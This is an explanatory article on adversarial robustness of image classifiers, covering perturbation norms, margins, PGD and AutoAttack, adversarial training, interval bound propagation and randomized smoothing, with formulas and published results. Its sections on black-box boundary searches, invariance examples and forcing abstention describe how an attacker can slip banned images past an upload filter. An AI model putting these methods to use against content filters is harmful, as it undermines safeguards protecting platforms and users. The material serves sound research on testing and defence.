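# How a classifier's tolerance of small input changes can be exploited, and how to test for it

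## What it means for a classifier to tolerate small changes

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, an email or a file, and returns one label from a fixed list. Spam filters, malware scanners and the systems that screen uploaded images are all classifiers, and they all face people who want them to return the wrong label. In 2013 two research groups independently showed how to compute slight changes that make a neural network mislabel an image, according to a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025). A person may see no difference between the altered image and the original.

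Much of the defensive work since the attacks of 2013 has tried to make classifiers keep the same label when the input changes slightly. This property, called tolerance, blocks those attacks up to some size of change. But a small change sometimes alters the correct label, and a tolerant classifier may then wrongly keep the old one.

### Regions, boundaries and margins

An upload filter might label each image "allowed" or "banned". We can draw every possible image as a point on a sheet of paper, with similar images close together. The filter divides the sheet into two decision regions, one per label, and the line between them is the decision boundary. A change to an image x is called a perturbation, written δ, and it moves the image's point from x to x + δ. The filter's tolerance at x is the set of all perturbations that leave the label unchanged.

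A flat sheet has two dimensions, but the space of real images has far more. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, so its space has 3,072 dimensions. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) sampled images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence. By one measure, those images varied along about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied along about 10. A class's decision region therefore includes vast numbers of images that no person would put in that class.

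To call a change small, one needs a way to measure it, and the field uses several. Each is a norm. Take an image of four grey pixels with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), say (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9). An attacker brightens the second pixel by 0.3 and darkens the third by 0.4. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels, which gives 2. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, 0.4. Suppose the attacker had instead altered all four pixels by 0.25 each:

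| Perturbation δ | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two changes are the same size in ℓ2, but the second is twice as large as the first in ℓ0 and smaller in ℓ∞.

A budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation that a test or a defence allows in a stated norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, set the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change all 3,072 numbers in an image by about 3% of the brightness range, which produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single number by half the brightness range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A claim of tolerance is therefore hard to interpret unless it states both the norm and the budget.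 *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a defended model that withstands faint changes across the entire image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels.

The margin of an image is its distance to the nearest point where the label switches. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, write it, in essence, as

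margin(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where f(x) is the label that the classifier returns and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm. If the margin exceeds ε, no perturbation within the budget changes the label. The margin records only the shortest way out, though. The tolerance usually reaches much further in other directions, just as a house near one edge of a country may be a long way from the other borders.

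Nobody can compute the exact margin of a large neural network in reasonable time, but one can find a perturbation that changes the label, and its size is an upper limit on the margin. The word "margin" also has other meanings, as *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) warns. One is the gap between a classifier's two highest output scores. In most of the robust models that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, this gap rose and fell with the distance to the boundary, with a correlation of up to 0.86. Anyone who can see the scores of such a model can therefore roughly estimate that distance without extra computation.

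### The true label

So far the sheet has only the filter's line on it. A second line separates the images that really are acceptable from those that are not. An input's true label is the one a competent human judge, or another agreed standard, would give it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this standard a labelling oracle and write the label it gives as O(x). They also allow the label "none of these", written ⊥, for an image distorted beyond recognition.

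The standard for a small change can be something other than appearance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that for malware, what matters is whether the altered program still does its harm. An attacker may rewrite most of the file as long as it still behaves the same way, so the number of changed bytes is a poor guide to the true label.

A classifier can tolerate small changes well without having learned the true line. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four classifiers trained to withstand perturbations on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. They steered an image generator until two of the classifiers gave the same picture different labels, each with high probability. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the images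 generated to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time.

That result is partly due to the design. The two classifiers disagree on every image, so exactly one of them can match any given choice, and their average agreement with participants must be 50%. A more telling comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These images were deliberately made difficult, and the gap may well be smaller on everyday photographs. Still, the classifiers clearly judge some images differently from people, and an attacker can search for such images.

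### Two opposite errors

With two lines, a small move can go wrong in two ways. Let x be an image that the classifier labels correctly, so that f(x) = O(x), and let x* be an altered version with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

A *sensitivity example* crosses the classifier's line and stays on the same side of the true one:

f(x*) ≠ f(x) and O(x*) = O(x).

Adding faint noise to a banned picture can make a filter return "allowed", even though the picture is still banned. This is what most people mean by an adversarial example.

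An *invariance example* crosses the true line and stays on the same side of the classifier's:

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥.

For example, a small added detail turns an acceptable picture into a banned one, but the filter still returns "allowed". The altered picture must have a definite new true label, so destroying the image does not count.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced invariance examples and put no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit because the attack is trivial without one, since any banned picture the filter already misses would count as an "altered version" of any allowed one.

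Jacobsen and colleagues also noticed that, with no limit on the size of the change, the same input can be an example of both errors. Suppose a banned picture sits in the strip between the two lines, where the filter returns "allowed". It is a sensitivity example if someone reached it from a banned picture that the filter caught, and an invariance example if they started from an acceptable picture. A test that starts from the acceptable picture and only checks that the label stays the same will record the filter's mistake as a success.

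### What an attacker may know

How hard it is to find such inputs depends on what the attacker can see. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, including its internal parameters, from black-box attackers, who can at most submit inputs and read the replies. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may know, for example, the model's design but not its parameters. For black-box attackers, it also matters a lot whether the system returns scores, meaning a confidence for each label, or only the label.

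An attacker can do damage while seeing only the classifier's labels. The attacker starts with one image that the filter allows and one that it bans, then submits the image halfway between them. The label identifies a half of the segment that the boundary must cross. Repeating this twenty times, each time on the half just identified, locates a boundary point to within a millionth of the segment's length. The Boundary Attack, the earliest label-only method in NIST's account, moves at random along the boundary from there. Later methods need fewer queries, and recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. An attacker can also skip most of the querying by training a substitute model, attacking that, and trying the results on the real target.

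Carlini and colleagues advise defenders not to rely on keeping their method secret. Following a rule from cryptography, they recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, and keeping secret only what is easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. Randomness drawn afresh for each input meets these conditions, but a fixed random offset added to every output does not, because a few queries would expose it.

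### How an attack searches

The standard white-box search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label y. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for ℓ∞ budgets, it goes like this:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
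2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel the direction (brighter or darker) that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α in that direction.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then perhaps begin again from a new random point.

In symbols, one round is x_next = Π(x_now + α · sign(∇L(x_now, y))), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and Π the projection. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and a pixel started at 0.50. If the search has brought it to 0.57 and the next step adds 0.04, the projection reduces the result from 0.61 to 0.60. The attack works because thousands of tiny changes to individual pixels all push the score the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as the reason that high dimension helps the attacker.

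Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. This was too optimistic about PGD as people ran it in practice. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that a badly chosen step size or the usual loss can make PGD fail. With that loss, the gradient rounds to zero if a classifier's scores are extreme enough, so PGD has no direction to search in. One CIFAR-10 model classified 79.67% of its test images correctly under an improved PGD with the usual loss, but only 40.22% under a wider set of attacks.

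That wider set is AutoAttack. It has four members:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss, which adjusts its own step size as it goes.
- Auto-PGD with a loss that is immune to the scale of the scores, aimed in turn at nine particular wrong labels.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which uses only scores and random trial changes, and so still works where gradients are useless.

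The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein applied all four to 49 published models without random components. For all but one model, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it is still the usual benchmark in 2026. All four attacks look only for changes to an image that alter the model's prediction, not for changes that alter the true label.

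### Robust accuracy and its assumption

The figure that comes out of such a test is robust accuracy. For n test images xᵢ with labels yᵢ,

robust accuracy at ε = (1/n) × the number of images for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right and whose margin is larger than ε. An attack may miss a perturbation that would change the classifier's answer, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the real one. It also depends on the chosen ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking, so they recommend reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε.

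The formula assumes that every altered version of an image keeps the original's label yᵢ, and neither a better attack nor a longer curve removes that assumption. Croce and colleagues write that the allowed changes "typically" come from a set chosen so that the true label stays the same. Carlini and colleagues describe the same assumption behind the usual definition of an adversarial example. Computation on the classifier can't confirm the assumption, because it concerns how people would label the altered images, and Tramèr and colleagues found altered handwritten digits for which it is false. When an alteration does change the true label, the formula still counts the original label as correct and would count the new one as an error.

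Ideally, the requirement would be f(xᵢ + δ) = O(xᵢ + δ), where O(xᵢ + δ) is the true label of the altered image. This is hard to automate because O is usually a person.

### Three ways to exploit tolerance

An attacker can use an invariance example to get past a filter. The attacker starts with an input the filter correctly allows, then changes it enough to alter its true label while staying within the region the filter allows. A wider tolerance leaves more room for such changes.

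An attacker can also *reach a stable wrong answer*. A sensitivity example that only just crosses the boundary is fragile. FAB stops at or very near the boundary, where a slight variation is likely to undo its effect, so Croce and Hein left it out of their tests on classifiers with random components. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has switched, and can move an image far enough into the wrong region that its label is as stable as a correct one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that images from an ordinary PGD attack aimed at a chosen wrong label kept that label about 95% of the time under the random alterations used in training. The attack's budget was 16/255, twice the usual one.

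An attacker can also *use the tolerance as information*, without needing any wrong answer. Margins differ between inputs, and an outsider who sees only the labels can estimate them by making many queries to find the boundary. If a model's margins tend to be larger around its training examples than around new ones, a large margin suggests that a particular record was in the training data. NIST calls trying to determine this "membership inference" and classifies it as a privacy attack. If the record is medical, learning that it was in the training data may by itself reveal a diagnosis.

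## How augmentation, adversarial training and smoothing create tolerance

What an attacker can exploit depends on the size and kind of changes a classifier tolerates, and developers influence both through their choice of method. Training on randomly altered images makes a classifier keep its answer under most changes of a given size. Adversarial training makes it withstand the attacks that its developers ran. Developers can use interval bound propagation and randomized smoothing to prove, for a particular image, that no change up to some size alters the answer. All four methods train the classifier to give an altered image the same label as the original, even if the alteration changes what the image shows.

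### Training on random changes

In ordinary training, a program feeds a network batches of labelled images, computes the loss, and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters, written θ) to lower it. Augmentation adds one step. Before each image goes in, the program shifts it, mirrors it or adds random noise, and leaves its label alone. The network sees a different version of the image each time. If the alteration is noise z, training looks for the θ that minimises

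the average, over images (x, y) and random z, of L(θ, x + z, y).

Because the loss is an average over noise patterns, it barely changes if one pattern in a million makes the network mislabel an image, but an attacker needs only that one pattern.

A linear classifier shows how large the gap between random and deliberate changes can be. It multiplies each of the d numbers in an image by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and picks one of two labels according to whether the total w·x + b is positive. Its boundary is flat, and an image's distance from it, called the margin, is m = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. An attacker who knows the weights can move the image straight towards the boundary, which takes a change of length m. A random change of length r is mostly parallel to the boundary and typically moves the image only about r/√d towards or away from it, so r has to be about √d times m to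 cross it. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the random change has to be about 55 times as long as the attacker's.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves this scaling for linear classifiers. The exact multiple depends on how often a random change may cross the boundary. At 55 times the margin, roughly one random change in six crosses it. If only one in a hundred may cross, the paper's bounds give a multiple between 17 and 38 for an input of this size.

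They also measured the gap on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a linear classifier that separated 4s from 5s. With every image scaled to length 1, the smallest change that flipped the label averaged 0.08, while random noise had to reach 0.97 before 1% of attempts flipped it. The nearest image of the other digit was on average 0.72 away, so the classifier usually kept its answer under random changes larger than that distance. Two classifiers with curved boundaries were more tolerant of both kinds of change, but the random noise needed to flip the label in 1% of attempts was still more than ten times as large as the smallest change that flipped it.

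Neural networks behave similarly. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and attacked every correctly classified test image along the gradient of the loss. The attack succeeded on more than 80% of these images in 40 of the 45 pairs. The smallest successful change had an average ℓ2 length of 0.35 to 1.47, depending on the pair, so some were well above the usual budget of 0.5.

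They then gave each vulnerable image 2,000 random perturbations of the same length as its successful attack. In every pair, at most 0.26% of the test images changed label under any of the 2,000. Even when the random perturbations were five times as long as the attack, typically fewer than 5% of the images changed label under any of them. The boundary evidently runs close to most images, but only in one or a few directions, which random sampling almost never hits.

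Sutton and colleagues explain this with a simple model. The points of each class are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the two balls are 0.1 apart. The classifier's boundary is flat and runs halfway between the centres. In two dimensions, the balls would overlap almost completely and the classifier would be nearly useless. But in a space of many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so nearly every point is on the correct side of the boundary, about 0.05 from it.

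With 10,000 dimensions, their theorems give the following:

- The classifier mislabels at most about two points in a million.
- A well-aimed change of length 0.1 fools it on all but about two points in a million.
- A random change of length up to 0.1 leads to a wrong label at most about three times in 100,000.

The random change is so harmless because it typically moves a point only about 0.001 towards the boundary, which is 0.05 away. In a variant with two half-balls that touch, random changes caused errors at a noticeable rate, and adding dimensions made little difference. So a slight margin lets a classifier pass a random test that it would fail with no margin, even though it remains easy to attack.

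Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a representative set of class pairs with a range of added noise, the strongest of which could change a pixel by the entire brightness scale. The networks remained about as easy to attack as before, and the heavy noise made them much less accurate.

### Training on the worst change found

Adversarial training replaces the random alteration with a deliberate one. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as a min-max problem:

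find the θ that minimises the average, over images (x, y), of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it counts each image at its worst. In practice one round goes like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. For each image, start at a random point within the budget and run the PGD search against the network as it now stands.
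3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust θ to lower that loss, then move on to the next batch.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used seven PGD steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10, within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 from the original image. Each step needs its own gradient calculation, so each training update takes about eight gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

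It isn't obvious that step 4 should work, because when θ changes, a different perturbation may become the worst one, and the network could become vulnerable to that one instead. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the true maximum gives a valid direction for lowering that maximum when the functions are smooth. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not perfectly smooth and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

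The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Under attack, its accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. These accuracies are clearly higher than an undefended network's, but they fall as the attacker takes more steps, as one would expect when a network is trained only on the changes found during training.

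Adversarial training can fail entirely if the attack used in training is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a single gradient step and a large budget, the attack produced such a narrow range of perturbations that the network learned to recognise those specifically. It had no resistance to PGD and did poorly on unaltered images. Weak attacks also give misleading test results. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7 after testing with a single step. Mądry and colleagues point out that a budget above 0.5 allows an attacker to turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly.

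Network size matters too. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes ended up returning one class for every image, which made them tolerant of any input change but useless as classifiers. Separating whole neighbourhoods of images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

Adversarial training can also make a classifier tolerate changes so large that the tolerance is no longer clearly desirable. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on ℓ∞ changes, but it also kept quite good accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 4.5. They said changes of that size could confuse even a person.

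Even a long search can miss a perturbation that works. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give the example of a handwritten 8. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, a small network still labelled it "eight" after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points, but an exhaustive search within the same budget found a version that the network labelled "two".

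### Proof by interval arithmetic

Gowal and colleagues' method, interval bound propagation, needs no search because it follows a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Every pixel starts as an interval, from its value minus ε to its value plus ε, and each layer turns the intervals it receives into new ones.

Suppose one pixel lies between 0.5 and 0.7, another lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and a unit in the network computes 2 times the first minus 3 times the second. The middle of the result is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.3. Its half-width is (2 + 3) × 0.1 = 0.5, because in the worst case both pixels shift the result in the same direction, so the result lies between −0.2 and 0.8. Many networks then replace negative values with zero, which leaves an interval from 0 to 0.8. At the last layer, each label has an interval of possible scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct label exceeds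 the highest possible score of every other label, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer.

The method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, but its intervals can be far too wide. If two units both copy the same pixel, their difference is always zero. Interval arithmetic treats the units as independent, so it allows a difference as large as the full width of the pixel's interval. This extra width can build up over many layers and make the bounds useless.

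Gowal and colleagues found that training can fix much of this. Their loss adds the ordinary loss to the loss on the worst scores the intervals permit. Training starts with the ordinary loss alone and a budget of zero, then gradually raises both the budget and the weight of the worst-case part. The network adapts until its intervals are fairly tight. They then checked the trained networks with slower, more exact methods, and counted an image as a failure if the solver ran out of time. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, they proved that 92% of test images kept the correct label under every allowed change. The figure was only 32% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and about 6% on ImageNet at 1/255, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

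Methods that pass bounds through the layers still take too much time and memory for complex models, according to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025). They also need special training and suit only some network designs. Methods that limit how fast a network's scores can change with the input can be ten times faster than randomized smoothing, but they restrict the network's design and often prove smaller radii. Smoothing works with almost any network because it treats the network as a black box, changing only the inputs and how the answers are counted.

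### Proof by voting among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from any base classifier f. For an image x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise is added to x. This noise changes each pixel value independently, by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Nobody can run f on every noisy copy, so the computer takes a sample. In Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certification works as follows:

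1. Make 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and note the most frequent label, A.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them f labels A.
3. From that count, compute a lower limit pA on the true share of noisy copies that f labels A. The calculation has at most a 0.1% chance of setting the limit too high.
4. If pA is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the label A and a certified radius.

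The radius comes from a theorem. Let pB be an upper limit on the share of any other label. Then g returns A for every x + δ whose ℓ2 distance from x is below

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. It is 0 at p = 0.5 and about 1.28 at p = 0.90. A simple safe choice is pB = 1 − pA, which treats all the remaining copies as votes for a single rival. The two terms then have equal size and opposite signs, so the formula becomes r = σΦ⁻¹(pA). For σ = 0.25:

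| pA | pB = 1 − pA | Φ⁻¹(pA) | Certified radius r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 3.09 | 0.77 |

The first row illustrates why the theorem is true. The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and f labels 90% of it A. An attacker who adds δ to the image shifts the entire cloud by δ. In the worst case for the defender, the other 10% all lies beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Because the noise follows a bell curve, that boundary is 1.28σ from x, or 0.32 when σ = 0.25. As long as δ is shorter than that, more than half of the shifted cloud is still on A's side, and A wins the vote.

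Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because a larger one would be false for the flat-boundary classifier. For a base classifier with a different boundary, the real tolerance may be larger than the certified radius. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, looked for signs of this in CIFAR-10 models smoothed with uniform noise. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the share of votes for the label rose as the noise spread wider, which cannot happen where this kind of certificate is exact. A certified radius is therefore a lower bound on the tolerance, and an attacker who wants to change what an image shows without changing its label may be able to make larger changes than the certificate indicates.

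Random noise helps here, though it did little in the experiments of Sutton and colleagues, because of its size. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.25 × 55, or about 14, which is about 24 times a certified radius of 0.58. For a linear classifier, too, the random change that crosses the boundary 1% of the time is about 24 times as long as the shortest change that crosses it. Smoothing converts a tolerance of very large random changes, which training can produce, into a guarantee against much smaller deliberate ones.

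The base classifier f has to classify images well despite that noise, which an ordinary network doesn't do. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on images with noise of the same σ. This is plain augmentation, which gives no worst-case protection by itself, but the vote adds that protection.

### What sampling costs

The number of copies limits the radius that smoothing can prove. If f labels 90 out of 100 copies A, the lower limit pA is only about 0.775, and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.19. If f labels 90,000 out of 100,000 copies A, pA is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.316, close to the ideal 0.32.

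The number of copies, n, also limits how large the radius can be. Even if all n copies receive the label A, the true share might be slightly below 1, because a sample can miss a rare exception. With an error chance α, the best available lower limit on the share is α^(1/n). For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, that is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. The largest possible radius is then about 3.8σ, which Cohen and colleagues round to 4σ. A million copies would raise it only to about 4.35σ. This limit applies even to a base classifier that returns A for every input, although its real tolerance is unlimited.

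Larger radii therefore call for larger σ, and more noise makes the images harder to classify. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report the best σ they found for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Correct label, no attack | Correct label, certified at that radius | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel value to change from black to white, or a thousand pixel values to change by about 3% of the brightness range each.

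The guarantee is also much weaker in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2. Because an ℓ∞ change can alter every input value at once, a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.7/255. Covering the usual limit of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which 100,000 noisy copies can't certify unless σ is at least 0.46. Ettedgui and colleagues list several proofs that this problem grows with the input's dimension.

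Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on their graphics card to certify one ImageNet image. To get a label without a radius, they used fewer copies and had the system abstain unless the leading label was clearly ahead of the second. With 100 copies, this took 0.15 seconds and the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can try to cause abstention. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius cannot make g return another label, but it may bring the vote so close to a tie that the sampled version abstains most of the time. How much this helps an attacker against an upload filter depends largely on what happens to the images the filter declines to label.

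### How smoothing redraws the regions

The choice of σ affects the shape of the decision regions as well as the trade-off between accuracy and radius, and some classes lose far more than others. Suppose a class occupies a small pocket inside the region of another class. Even for an image in the middle of the pocket, most noisy copies may fall outside it, so the surrounding class wins the vote. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.25 nearly always has a length close to 14. If the pocket is a ball of radius 9, practically every noisy copy of its central image lands outside, and the smoothed classifier never returns that class.

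Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*. With c classes and d dimensions, a ball-shaped region of radius R vanishes once σ exceeds R√c/√d. Any bounded region shrinks when σ is large enough. Narrow regions that extend to infinity in one direction, such as cones, also recede at the tip but never vanish. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes how large or unbounded regions expand into the space that the compact ones lose.

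These thresholds are within the range that developers use. When brightness runs from 0 to 1, every image lies in a ball of radius √d/2 centred on uniform mid-grey. Mohapatra and colleagues show that a class whose region fits inside this ball loses all its certificates once σ reaches 0.708, at any image resolution. Published smoothed classifiers have used σ values up to 1.0. A real classifier's class regions may well extend beyond the set of valid images, so we can't tell from the theorem what happens to any particular network.

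However, their measurements show large differences between classes. On CIFAR-10, with a base classifier trained on matching noise, the smoothed classifier at σ = 0.12 correctly labelled 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles. At σ = 1.00 it correctly labelled 22% of cats and 68% of ships. The average certified radius of correctly classified images conceals this loss of accuracy, because it rose from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3.00. The average over all images, counting each mistake as zero, peaked at about 0.5 and then fell to 0.32.

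Training on noise reduces the problem but does not remove it. Without such training, the worst class at σ = 0.12 had an accuracy of 0% and the best had 100%, since the smoothed classifier assigned nearly everything to a few classes. Noise training pushes the borders of compact classes outward, which offsets some of the shrinkage. Mohapatra and colleagues tried to strengthen this effect by using many noisy copies of each training image at a time. The table gives the accuracy of the worst and best classes:

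| σ | 1 noisy copy | 25 noisy copies | 50 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67% and 94% | 78% and 96% | 68% and 97% |
| 0.50 | 46% and 84% | 52% and 81% | 0% and 87% |
| 1.00 | 22% and 73% | 27% and 72% | 3% and 64% |

Going from one copy to 25 narrowed the gap a little, but going to 50 made it much wider. A suggested explanation is that at high noise levels the outward push can go too far, so that some compact classes take space from all the others.

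If banned pictures form a compact pocket inside a much larger allowed region, a higher σ moves the boundary inward, and the filter will pass some banned pictures near the edge that nobody has altered. These pictures may also receive a certificate. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of label and does not show that the label is right.

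## Proofs that one tolerance radius cannot suit every input

Adversarial training, interval bounds and randomized smoothing all require the developer to choose how large a change the classifier should tolerate, and developers usually choose one radius for every input. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a radius can be both too small and too large for the same image, because it may exclude harmless changes that can still fool the classifier while including changes that alter the true label. Other proofs show how much damage a badly chosen radius can do and when a small one is safe.

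### The smallest change that alters the true label

For an input x with true label y, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation as

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which O(x + δ) is neither y nor ⊥.

Like the margin, ε*(x) is the distance from x to a decision boundary, but it is measured to the true boundary instead of the classifier's. Human judgment determines the true boundary, so the classifier alone is not enough to compute ε*(x).

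Suppose a black-and-white image shows the digit 1 as a vertical stroke of 20 white pixels. Adding a bar of nine white pixels at the top turns it into a 7. The ℓ2 size of that change is √9 = 3, so ε*(x) is at most 3. Moving the stroke sideways by one column leaves it a 1, but 20 pixels go dark and 20 others light up, for an ℓ2 change of √40, or about 6.3. The 7 is therefore less than half as far from the original as the shifted 1 is.

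If no change smaller than 3 alters the label, a radius of 2.5 is safe from invariance examples, but it doesn't reach the shifted 1, which the classifier may call a 4. With a radius of 3.5, a classifier that keeps its answer throughout the radius has to call the 7 a "1". A radius of 6.4 covers the shifted 1, but it also covers the 7.

Once the radius exceeds ε*(x), the classifier is certain to misclassify the 7, whatever its design. The error on the shifted 1 is only possible, because the classifier may have learned about shifts in some other way, such as from shifted training images. A classifier could therefore get both images right, but requiring a constant answer within some ℓ2 radius cannot ensure that it does.

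### Why a better distance is hard to find

Whether the developer faces the choice above depends on how distance is measured. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true label if, for every input x, all inputs with the same true label as x are closer to x than any input with a different one. Under an aligned distance, a radius just below ε*(x) would include the whole class and nothing else. If the distance is misaligned, the developer faces the choice for at least one x.

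The usual norms clearly don't match how people perceive changes to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size left the goldfinch intact and was barely visible to a person.

They also prove that building a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Someone with such a distance for handwritten digits could store one example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest stored one. If the new image is a 3, alignment guarantees that it is closer to the stored 3 than to the other nine, so the label is always right. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could get a perfectly aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they get the same label and 1 if they don't.

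The lemma concerns perfect alignment over all inputs, which is a demanding standard. It does not rule out a distance that is correct for most images, or for all sufficiently small changes, and such a distance could still be very useful to a developer.

### Inputs that need different radii

Even with a reasonable distance, ε*(x) varies between inputs. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) illustrates this with four points on a plane. Two are on the left, at heights 0.9 and 1.1, and two are on the right, at heights 0.9 and 2. In each pair, the lower point has one label and the upper point has the other.

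The left-hand points are 0.2 apart, so no classifier can be correct everywhere within a radius larger than 0.1 around both. The right-hand points are 1.1 apart, which allows a radius of up to 0.55. A flat boundary at height 1 passes a test at radius 0.1 on all four points, although it runs needlessly close to the lower point on the right. Raising the radius to 0.5 would rule out a boundary that close, but it would also force an error on the left.

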